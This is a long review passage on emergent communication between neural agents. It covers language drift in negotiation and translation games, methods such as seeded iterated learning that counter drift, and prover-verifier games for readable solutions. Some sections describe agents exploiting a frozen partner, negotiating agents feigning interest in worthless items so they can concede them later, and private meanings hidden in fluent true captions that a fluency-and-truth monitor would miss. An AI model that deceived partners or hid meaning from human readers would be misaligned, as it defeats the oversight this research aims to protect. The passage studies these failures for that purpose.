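To test whether the symbols stood for kinds of object, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the teacher used for them most often. They then measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. For example, if a symbol covers six weapons and four mammals, six of the ten count. Purity reached 46%, 27 percentage points higher than if the symbols were assigned at random. Even the teacher with two symbols seemed to separate living from non-living things.

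The agents might still have relied on details of particular photographs. In a second version, the teacher and learner saw different pictures of the same two concepts. For a dog, the teacher might see a Chihuahua and the learner a Boston terrier. Purity rose slightly, from 41% to 45% in one configuration. Lazaridou and colleagues took the results as a sign that the symbols captured general properties of objects.

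In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both versions and then tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise patterns. Agents trained on identical photographs picked the right pattern 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise contained no objects such as cats or cars, so the agents did not need to recognise objects to pick the right pattern.

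When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the teacher's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. A symbol therefore seems to describe how the target differs from the other picture, perhaps that it has more of some visual feature. If weapons often have more of that feature than mammals do, the teacher will use the symbol for weapons more often than chance, which could explain the purity scores.

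The agents' internal representations also moved away from human categories. In the version with identical photographs, the two agents' similarity scores for pairs of pictures had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the scores from the network that had processed the photographs. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27 for the teacher, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. A person who compiled a glossary from the photographs would therefore find real patterns but still be wrong about what the symbols mean.

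### Regular codes under tight limits

A code is regular, or compositional, if separate parts of a message stand for separate parts of its content. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) looks for conditions that produce such codes. Each of the 64 objects in its experiments has one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One agent, the answerer, sees the object, so it is the teacher. The other, the questioner, has to report two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. The agents have two exchanges, each with one question symbol and one answer symbol.

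The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which were new combinations of familiar colours, shapes and styles. All the pairs had perfect accuracy on the training objects. On the new ones, guessing would get both attributes right about 6% of the time.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer remember the first exchange? | Both attributes right on new objects |
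|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, so the agents had no agreed pair for an object they had never seen. Twelve answer symbols are enough for one per colour, shape and style. But two answers allow 12 × 12 = 144 combinations, and the questioner only has to distinguish 16 pairs of values. The extra combinations let the agents use a code in which the second answer could only be understood together with the first.

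The last setting tightly constrains the code. The answerer has no memory, so it always gives the same answer to the same question about the same object, whichever exchange it is in. With four possible answers to each question, two answers give 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of values. Suppose the questioner always uses questions X and Y to find out colour and shape, and X and Z to find out colour and style. Since no combination is spare, the first task requires the answer to X to depend only on colour and shape, and the second requires it to depend only on colour and style, so it must depend on colour alone. The agents learned a code like this, with one question for each attribute.

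The code was still arbitrary. The answer "1" meant blue after one question and triangle after another. There are 6 ways to match three questions with three attributes and 24 ways to match four answers with the values of each attribute, so 6 × 24³ = 82,944 regular codes would have worked equally well. A person would need a key to read this one, though a short key would be enough. Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so their results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

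### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether networks also use shorter messages for more common inputs. The teacher received one of 1,000 inputs. The most common came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. In one setting, the teacher had an alphabet of 40 symbols, one of which marked the end of the message, and each message could be up to 30 symbols long. There are 1 + 39 + 1,521 = 1,561 possible messages of three symbols or fewer, including the end marker, which is enough to give every input its own message.

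The trained pairs identified more than 99% of the inputs, but their messages averaged 29.4 in length, weighted by how often each input occurred. The most common inputs had the longest messages. By the same measure, the thousand most common English words average 3.7 in length.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the cause to the learner. Untrained teachers showed no preference for long messages, but untrained learners represented the trained teachers' messages as further apart than those of other codes, including human languages, which made them easier to tell apart. Training did not penalize long messages, so nothing opposed the learner's preference. When the researchers added a penalty proportional to length, the average length fell to 7.2 and common inputs got short messages, although fewer training runs succeeded.

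### Agents that do not understand themselves

In all these games, one agent always knows the answer and the other always needs it. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), two agents can swap these roles. One sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and they take turns sending one of ten symbols until either of them picks a tool. Both receive a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. The agents communicate in order to do another task, as do the agents that forage together in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025).

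Pairs with memory chose the better tool 97.4% of the time, compared with 88.5% when the researchers blocked their messages. Success without messages was high because some tools are more useful than others whatever the fruit. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, success fell to 67%, well below that of agents that could not communicate.

The reason is that training never connects an agent's way of sending with its own way of receiving. When an agent describes a fruit, its symbols have to suit the other agent's way of reading them. The pair therefore ends up with two separate codes, one for each direction, and an agent that meets its copy sends in one and reads in the other. Bouchacourt and Baroni confirmed this with a program that learned to tell from the messages which fruit and tools were in play. After they swapped the agents' roles, the program did no better than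 a guess based on how common each item was.

They call such private codes idiolects, the linguists' term for one person's way of speaking. So a human who has worked out what one agent's symbols mean cannot assume that its partner uses them the same way. Graesser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler game, in which a common language appeared only in larger communities.

### What a partner's adaptation contributes to the loss

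Several methods limit how closely two agents adapt to each other without freezing either of them for good. Rita and colleagues (2022) offer a way to describe what these methods change, by splitting the loss into an information term and a co-adaptation term. Let $p(x\mid m)$ be the probability that the target is $x$ when the teacher has sent message $m$, and $q(x\mid m)$ the probability that the learner gives it. For a learner that names the target, the average loss is

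$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(x\mid m)\big]=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_m\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid m)\big)\Big]}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

The information term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the code perfectly. The co-adaptation term is the extra loss that arises because the actual learner reads the messages differently from that ideal learner.

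Suppose there are four equally likely objects. One teacher uses a different symbol for each object, so its information term is 0. Another uses one symbol for the first two objects and a second symbol for the other two, so its information term is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A new learner that gives every object a probability of 1/4 has a loss of log 4 ≈ 1.39 with either teacher. Practice can reduce the loss to 0 with the first teacher but only to 0.69 with the second.

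Neither term changes if both agents relabel their symbols in the same way. The split can still define readability if a person's guesses replace $q$. The co-adaptation term is then small only if the person reads the messages much as the trained learner does, and it becomes very large if the person confidently swaps two symbols.

### Replacing the learner

If the teacher regularly gets a new learner, a code that suits only the old one is no longer useful. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested whether this leads to better codes. Each of their 32 objects had one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The teacher sent two symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the learner picked the target from five objects. In one condition, the researchers replaced the learner with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, using 50 learners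 in total. In the other, the same learner stayed for all 300,000 steps. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

Both conditions ended with about 97% success. To measure how easy the final codes were to learn, the researchers froze each teacher and trained 30 new learners with it. These learners learned the codes from the replacement condition faster. When the same learner stayed throughout, the code became harder for newcomers to learn as training went on.

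Li and Bowling measured regularity by topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A perfectly regular code scores 1. The score rose to 0.59 with replacement, still far from perfect, and fell to 0.51 without it.

In one of the best codes, which scored 0.97, "cc" meant red circle, "cg" red square, "bc" black circle and "bg" black square. The letter c stands for red in the first position and for a circle in the second. A reader could decode almost all 32 messages with a glossary of twelve entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, but nobody could guess the meanings from the letters. The experiment did not involve human readers.

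The benefit came from the disruption a new learner causes. When one arrives, success drops to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The teacher also gets a small bonus for varying its messages, which has more influence while the reward is low. The teacher may then unlearn some of its old conventions and settle on ones the new learner picks up more quickly. When the researchers halved the bonus, there was too little exploration for replacing the learner to show an effect.

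Replacing the learners in a group one at a time caused less disruption. With ten learners, each replacement lowered average success only to about 82%, because the other nine still understood the teacher. The codes were harder for newcomers to learn than those from the single-learner version, and topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59, so replacing all the learners together helped more than having many of them.

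### Populations and unequal learning speeds

*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) describes a different result in humans. When groups of four to eight people invented languages, the larger groups produced more regular ones. The usual explanation is that a person cannot remember the peculiarities of many partners, so the group converges on a system that everyone can work out.

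Networks have not shown the same effect reliably. In 2022, Chaabouni and colleagues trained populations of up to 100 agents to pick out photographs from as many as 1,024 candidates. According to Galke and colleagues' summary, larger populations did not develop more regular codes, or codes that were consistently easier for new learners to acquire. Tieleman and colleagues had earlier found that larger communities developed less idiosyncratic codes, but their agents' messages were lists of continuous numbers, not symbols.

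In the other 2022 paper by Rita and colleagues, population size alone also made no difference, but larger populations did develop more structured codes when the agents had different learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes an agent, so an agent with a rate of zero is frozen. Unequal rates lie between joint training and best-response training, because the slower agent changes little while the faster one adapts to it. The slower agent's use of symbols may be no closer to human language than any other network's, so the meaning of each symbol is still arbitrary even when the code is more structured.

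Galke and colleagues suggest that networks lack two human constraints. A large network can memorise a separate habit for each partner, so it gains little from a common system. Most experiments also give the sending and receiving roles to different networks, whereas people can say whatever they can understand. Galke and colleagues propose limiting the networks' capacity and using one set of weights for both roles. The second change would address idiolects directly, but neither would give the agents information about which symbol a human expects. In their review, they mention no test in which people read these populations' codes.

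### A teacher that trains alone first

Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, trained the teacher before giving it a partner. Their agents move through a simple grid world and follow instructions such as "put the green box next to the green ball". The teacher, which they call the Guide, learns to imitate an expert's actions. Its network must compress everything it has perceived into a message of two symbols, each with three possible values, which allows only nine messages. Because the Guide then chooses its action from that message, it is in effect the first learner of its own code.

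The researchers then gave these messages to a new learner at every step. The learner learned its tasks much faster than one without a Guide, even when the Guide had trained on a different task. Mul and colleagues call the code highly interpretable because the messages corresponded closely to actions and to what was in view. For instance, the Guide always took the same action after one particular message. The researchers could also steer agents by sending messages in the code.

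The small number of messages and their direct link to actions probably explain much of this success. The Guide was not frozen in the second stage, and the link between messages and actions became less sharp as the Guide and the new learner trained together. Milli and colleagues saw a similar pattern when joint training followed a sensible start. The researchers who judged the code interpretable also had complete records of messages and actions, which an ordinary reader would not have.

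### Word-like tokens and tests with people

In a later picture game, people who received a purely invented code did no better than chance. Researchers who want people to use such codes therefore give the agents or the readers some help.

Lazaridou and colleagues had the teacher spend half of its training on the picture game and the other half learning the conventional names of 100 kinds of object, using the same 100 symbols for both tasks. They then showed people 298 pairs of new pictures, each with the word for the teacher's symbol, and asked which picture the word fitted better. People chose the target 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

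Few of these pictures clearly showed any of the 100 objects, so the teacher often had to use a word loosely. It used "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly. The result shows that human labels can carry over to new pictures, but not that people can read a code that agents invent without such labels.

In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a fixed number of tokens with learned positions in a continuous space. In most experiments, a symbol reaches the learner as a list of zeros with a single 1, so any two symbols are equally different. Tokens in a continuous space can be more or less similar, as words are for people and language models, which treat "car" as closer to "truck" than to "frog".

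The game encourages similar meanings to end up on neighbouring tokens, because noise sometimes makes the learner mistake a token for its neighbour, and some mistakes lose less reward than others. In the picture game, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and 0 for mistaking an animal for a vehicle. If noise causes a mistake 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975 for a token whose neighbour belongs to the same group, and 0.9 for one whose neighbour belongs to the other group.

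In the human test, people saw a chart of the tokens for ten kinds of object. Eight had English labels. One of the other two appeared without a label, and people had to decide which of two pictures it referred to. They were right 70% of the time on average across five trained models. Accuracy was 66% with a chart made from a language model's representations of the English words, and the difference was not statistically significant.

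One of the two pictures always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so a person only had to notice which group of labelled tokens was closer. The researchers had also made this division part of the reward. The test shows that people can extend a partly labelled code when its layout follows a distinction they share, though they would need those labels to start from.

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could learn such tokens by using them. In the game, a parent has to find a lost child on a grid, and the child can send one token to indicate where it is. Each person played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with a trained agent in the other role. Nobody explained the tokens, but people saw them on a chart. For half of the 76 participants, tokens close together on the chart usually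 stood for places close together on the grid. The other half saw ordinary symbols in random positions.

Teams with the learned tokens took an average of 12.74 steps to find the child, compared with 13.64 for the other teams (p = .017). Nearly all of the benefit came in rounds where the person was the child and chose which token to send (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's token, the difference was not significant, so the experiment gave no clear evidence that an orderly layout helped people read the agents' code.

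## Experiments with small agents that start from human language

People can rarely read a code that two agents invented from scratch, so researchers who want agents to talk with people often train them on human sentences first and then reward them for completing a task. The words start with their ordinary meanings, but nothing in the training preserves those meanings if both agents keep adapting to each other and the reward depends only on the task.

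### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained networks to bargain in English. Two agents see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them. Each agent has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole set, and scores the value of what it receives. If they fail to agree, both score 0, so they need to understand each other. But the game is only partly cooperative, because one agent's gain is often the other's loss.

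The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then improved a copy of it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the copy for negotiating good deals with a partner.

Lewis and colleagues used the original imitator as the partner and froze its weights because, they explain, updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". As a second safeguard, they made one ordinary update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. Mike Lewis's slides on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, list both measures as ways to keep the language human-like. The researchers report no version with only one of the measures, so the experiment doesn't show how much freezing contributed.

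Some agents also planned ahead. Before each message, they drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as 0.

| Agent | Agent and frozen imitator | Agent and human | Deals reached with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
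| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agents still wrote English that people could respond to, and few people seemed to realise they were talking to a machine. But reinforcement learning without planning raised the agent's score with the frozen imitator from 5.4 to 7.1 while lowering its score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. Even though the imitator was frozen, the trained agents had learned its weaknesses. They tended to repeat the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

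A familiar phrase can also lose its human meaning even when the agent's partner stays fixed. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned that such phrases make an offer more likely to succeed, because in the human negotiations they usually came at the end and the other person rarely went on bargaining.

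Other messages were easy to understand but misleading. Some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession.

### The story that Facebook shut the bots down

The agents' language became famous because of early runs in which both agents were learning. One agent wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me", with many more repetitions, and the other replied with strings such as "i can i i everything else". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interprets a similar string as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. In an interview that Snopes quotes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, similarly suggested that saying "the" five times might mean the speaker wants five copies of an item. These readings are plausible, but the negotiation paper reports no test of them.

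Facebook described the work, including the drift and both safeguards, in a blog post on 14 June 2017. By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that the company had shut down its bots because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) recounts that *The Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and that the Australian channel Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

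Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The researchers had stopped some experiments because they wanted bots that could talk with people, and then changed the training. The Independent's article about the shutdown now has a bracketed note making the same point.

Lewis said the agents produced gibberish because the early runs rewarded them only for achieving their goal, not for using good English. The theory of joint training would predict drift under such a reward even without the software bug that The Register blamed.

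Kahn wrote about the story again because Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had drawn similar headlines. He points out that the models behind those agents were no longer learning, so their posts about secret languages almost certainly had a different cause.

### Measuring drift with a translation game

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because an agent can reasonably say many things at each point. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which every message has a known correct meaning. The teacher translates a French sentence into English, and the learner, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Both agents first learn to translate using transcripts of talks. They then train together on captions of photographs, with a reward that depends only on the German translation.

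The researchers also checked the messages against human English translations of every caption. They scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The German score measures how well the pair does its task, and a fall in the English score indicates drift.

| Training on the captions | English score | German score |
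|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Teacher frozen, learner trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Joint training | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Joint training with an image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Joint training with a fluency term | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Joint training with both terms | 24.75 | 28.08 |

With joint training, the German score was about two points higher than with a frozen teacher, but the English score fell by more than half. BLEU penalises good paraphrases, so the lower English score doesn't prove that people could no longer read the messages. The examples are better evidence. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the teacher wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The learner still produced the German word for "man", although the teacher's message didn't mention a man.

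Some words took on new meanings. In one trained pair, the teacher used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mentioned a child. The training data never paired the word with children, so the agents must have adopted this use while training together. When the teacher wrote that a punk was sitting on something broken, the learner correctly produced the German for "a child is sitting on a rock", but a person reading the English would have imagined a different scene.

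To limit drift, Lee and colleagues added two terms to the teacher's reward. If $f$ is the French sentence, $m$ the teacher's English message, $g$ the correct German sentence and $v$ the photograph, the full reward is

$$R=\log p_{\text{learner}}(g\mid m)+\beta_1\log p_{\text{LM}}(m)+\beta_2\log p_{\text{image}}(v\mid m).$$

The first term rewards success at the task. The second is larger when a language model assigns the message a higher probability as English. The third is larger when a separate network, trained to match captions with pictures, can connect the message to the right photograph. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ weight the added terms.

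The fluency term alone cannot preserve meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a teacher that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but writes "democracy is a political system". The sentence is good English, and a learner could come to treat it as a code for the animals. The image term discourages this because the sentence doesn't match the photograph. With both terms in the reward, the researchers found no cases like "punk".

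The two terms also raised the German score, from 24.51 to 28.08. Lee and colleagues think that the extra terms kept the search among more useful codes. A restriction can never improve the best code available to a pair, but training doesn't necessarily find that code. In this game, keeping the language close to English therefore didn't reduce task performance. The jointly trained pair with both terms also did much better than the pair with a frozen teacher.

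### Seeded iterated learning

The image term requires a photograph for every sentence, which most tasks don't have. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, developed a method that needs no extra data. It takes its name from a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In the translation game, it works as follows:

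1. The software makes a temporary copy of the teacher and learner.
2. It trains the temporary pair jointly on the German score for 4,000 steps. The pair gets better at the task and starts to drift.
3. The temporary teacher translates French captions into English. The original teacher learns to imitate these translations, but for only 200 steps.
4. The software freezes the original teacher and trains the original learner with it for 300 steps.
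5. It discards the temporary pair and starts again from the updated originals.

The short lesson in step 3 acts as a filter because, in 200 steps, the original teacher can more easily learn a regular habit that appears in many sentences than an odd phrase that appears in only a few. In most rounds, a language model scored the original teacher's English after the lesson as more natural than the English the teacher had imitated.

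A consistent swap, such as "punk" for "child", is as regular as correct usage, so this filter might not remove it. The method also relies on where the original teacher starts. The first one learned from human translations, and each later one changes only a little.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with joint training and with a mixture in which the teacher keeps training on human translations while it plays the game. This mixture resembles the second safeguard in the negotiation experiment. They used a continuous approximation instead of reinforcement learning, so their figures differ slightly from those of Lee and colleagues.

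| Training on the captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Teacher frozen, learner trained | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Joint training | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Mixture, weight of human text 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Mixture, weight of human text 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Mixture, weight of human text 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. In another test, a network had to find the right photograph among 20 using only the English text. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before the game, 9.7% after joint training and 21.7% after seeded iterated learning.

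Some sentences were bad despite these averages. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the teacher wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Rare words caused many of these failures.

The protection lasted only while the method was in use. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and went on with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. Joint training had also undone a sensible start in the rectangle game.

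Continuing to train on human text has a similar weakness. In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that when agents trained on both the game and human text, their English score collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Counting the human text more heavily only delayed the collapse. At the time of the collapse, the changes to the network's weights that helped with the game were the opposite of those that helped with human text. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but left the teacher worse at predicting human translations. Combining the two methods, by adding human text to the temporary pair's training, kept the English score highest.

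In a small test in the first of the two papers, 22 people also chose the better of two English translations. When they could see the French, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from joint training in 88% of comparisons. They preferred them to translations from the teacher that had never played the game in 60% of comparisons, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The participants judged quality and did not have to act on what they read, so the test gives only indirect evidence about readability.

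### Joint and fixed learners compared

Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) used a picture game to train the same kinds of teacher both with a learner that trained jointly and with a fixed learner, then had people take the learner's place. The pictures are cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, and each has about six captions written by people. The results below come from the harder of two test sets, in which the target and the other picture look alike.

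The researchers first checked that captions were good enough for the task. When one person sent another a random caption of the target, the second person chose correctly in 81% of games. When the sender could see both pictures and pick a suitable caption, success rose to 97%. They then built several kinds of teacher:

- The invented code uses 100 symbols with no prior meaning, in messages of ten symbols. The teacher learns only from the reward.
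- Reward finetuning starts with a network that has learned to caption pictures, then adjusts its weights to increase the reward. A language penalty grows as its choice of words moves away from the original network's.
- Multi-task learning trains one network on human captions and on the game at the same time.
- A reranker leaves the captioning network frozen. That network proposes 20 captions for the target, and a small additional network learns which one to send.

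One of the two main rerankers, the product-of-experts reranker, can combine a learned score for each caption with the caption's probability under the captioning network. The version that the researchers trained with both learners used only the learned score.

The noisy-channel reranker estimates what a listener would do. If $s$ is a caption, $t$ the target's position, $u$ the pair of pictures and $u_t$ the target picture, the reranker favours captions with a high value of

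$$p(t\mid s,u)\;p(s\mid u_t).$$

The first factor is the estimated probability that a listener would choose the target after reading the caption. The second is the caption's probability as a description of the target. Suppose "Mike has a hat" fits both pictures, so its first factor is 0.5, and its second is 0.3, which gives a product of 0.15. If "Jenny has a ball" scores 0.9 and 0.2, its product is 0.18, and the reranker ranks it higher even though it is a less likely description. A helpful teacher in the theory of pedagogical reasoning also chooses examples based on what the learner will conclude from them, but here the teacher has to learn from the reward how its listener behaves.

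The researchers trained each English-language teacher twice, once with a joint learner and once with a fixed learner, the frozen network that had learned from distinctive human captions. They trained the invented code only with a joint learner. The table gives the share of games in which the listener found the target.

| Teacher | Joint training: own learner | Joint training: humans | Fixed learner: own learner | Fixed learner: humans |
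|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | 50% | – | – |
| Reward finetuning with language penalty | 79% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Multi-task learning | 94% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

The machines communicated best with the invented code, but people could only guess what it meant. The code didn't start from human language, so we can't attribute people's trouble reading it to joint training alone.

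For the other four teachers, human success with the fixed learner was higher than with joint training by six points for reward finetuning, five for the product-of-experts reranker and one for the noisy-channel reranker, but three points lower for multi-task learning. The average gain was about two points. The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each jointly trained teacher. If they collected as many for the teachers trained with a fixed learner, gains of five or six points are about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and chance could easily explain the two smaller differences.

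The way a teacher produced its sentences mattered more. With a joint learner, the noisy-channel reranker reached 86% with people, while reward finetuning reached only 75% even with a fixed learner. The original captioning network never played the game or saw the second picture, yet people who read its captions succeeded 78% of the time. With either learner, reward finetuning and multi-task learning did worse than this, while both rerankers did better because the game could change only which caption they sent, not how they wrote it.

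Without the language penalty, joint reward finetuning did even worse, and human success fell to 62%. One message was "it is camping" followed by more repetitions of "camping". Similar penalties remain important in training much larger language models.

The fixed learner predicted human understanding better before the teachers trained with it. When the researchers tested all the jointly trained teachers with it, its success significantly predicted people's. For the four types of teacher that used English, it scored on average 1.5 percentage points higher than people did. After those types of teacher had trained with the fixed learner, the gap grew to 6.5 points. It was largest for multi-task learning, where the fixed learner succeeded 80% of the time and people only 68%. The teachers had evidently learned to suit the fixed learner in ways that didn't help people, much as the trained negotiators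 had learned to wear down the frozen imitator.

Rerankers can only choose among the captions they are given, so the captioning network has to produce a useful one. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to do poorly with more general language models, whose output might not fit the situation.

### True captions with a private meaning

Poor grammar and misused words explain some of the human errors in the picture game. To test whether pragmatic drift could occur without either problem, Lazaridou and colleagues had a product-of-experts reranker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore fluent English and a true description of the target.

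They trained this reranker with a joint learner in three versions. In the first, they trained the reranker but froze the networks that process the pictures. In the second, they also trained the teacher's picture network, and in the third, both agents' picture networks. In every version, they trained the parts of the learner outside its picture network.

| Parts of the agents that training could change | Joint learner | Humans |
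|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and teacher's picture network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both picture networks | 96% | 88% |

As training changed more of the two agents, they understood each other better, but people understood them less. People did four points better than the learner in the first version and eight points worse in the last. Suppose people made mistakes only when a caption left them guessing between the pictures. Half of those guesses would be right, so the share of captions that left people guessing would have risen from 16% to 24%.

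In this test, the caption "Mike has a hat" fitted both pictures but still led the joint learner to the target. Lazaridou and colleagues did not decode the convention behind it.

For example, suppose both children wear hats in both pictures, so "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny has a hat" are true of either one. The teacher could learn to mention Mike when the target is the darker picture and Jenny when it is the lighter one. A learner that had adapted to this habit would always be right, while a person would be right half the time. The teacher would convey the private information through its choice between two true sentences. Selected training examples can pass on a trait that none of them mentions in the same way.

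A sentence can therefore be readable as English and still carry a private meaning. A monitor that checked each caption for grammar, fluency and truth would find nothing wrong, because people wrote all of them. The caption scores that Lazaridou and colleagues used for other kinds of drift don't depend on the second picture, so they can't show whether a caption distinguishes the two pictures.

The researchers detected the problem by comparing how often people and the joint learner succeeded. This comparison works in a game where both receive the same pictures and each message has one correct answer. Even then, it can miss a private meaning, because a person may find the target from a caption's ordinary meaning while the learner relies on something else. The comparison also requires a record of what the learner did with each message, because the difference would not be visible in the text alone.

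## Experiments with large language models

Large language models write whole solutions and explanations, while the teachers in the picture game sent one sentence at a time. The models also start with a much better command of human language. But their training often rewards a text only for the result it leads to, and that result can be right even if people can't understand the text.

### A small verifier and a large prover

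Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People had checked the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate when checking the trained model's, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

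The prover-verifier game adds a reader, a smaller model called the verifier. In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier provers and is then frozen while the prover learns to convince it. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining, before the game, used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

The prover's "sneaky" role makes a private code hard to maintain. If a prover and verifier came to use the opening word "Clearly" to mark a solution as correct, a sneaky prover could open its incorrect solutions the same way, and the next verifier would learn to ignore the word. The verifier needs features that incorrect solutions can't easily copy, such as sound steps.

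In the first round, helpful and sneaky solutions differed enough in style that a very small network could learn to tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier can learn to recognise such a difference in style instead of checking the mathematics. By the last round, the small network did little better than chance.

The results depended on the reward, and the version that worked best put convincingness first. For each batch of solutions to a problem, the software subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution with an above-average score earns the difference if its answer suits the prover's role and loses the difference if it doesn't. All other solutions earn −1. Suppose four solutions in the helpful role score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only the second is wrong. The average is 1.5, so they earn 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The last two are penalized even though they are correct,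 because they are less convincing than average. Under a different reward, which put the role first, the two styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

### Why the verifier goes first

Kirchner and colleagues describe the ideal outcome as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays its best response. Here the verifier $v$ commits first and the prover $\pi$ follows. If $R_V$ and $R_P$ are their rewards, then

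$$v^{*}=\arg\max_{v}\,R_V(v,\pi_v),\qquad \pi_v=\arg\max_{\pi}\,R_P(v,\pi).$$

The second equation is the same as best-response training of a teacher. The first defines the ideal verifier as the one that does best after the prover has adapted to it, whereas the learner in the rectangle game trained on random examples without regard to what a teacher might send. Training only approximates this ideal, by showing each new verifier the solutions that earlier provers wrote for earlier verifiers.

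The researchers proved that, for provers that could write any solution, such an equilibrium is equivalent to two properties together, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution.

A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so neither property concerns the steps. A verifier that could solve the problems itself could satisfy both properties by comparing the final answer with its own and ignoring the steps. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee readable solutions, and the method relies on the verifier being too weak to judge an answer without the steps.

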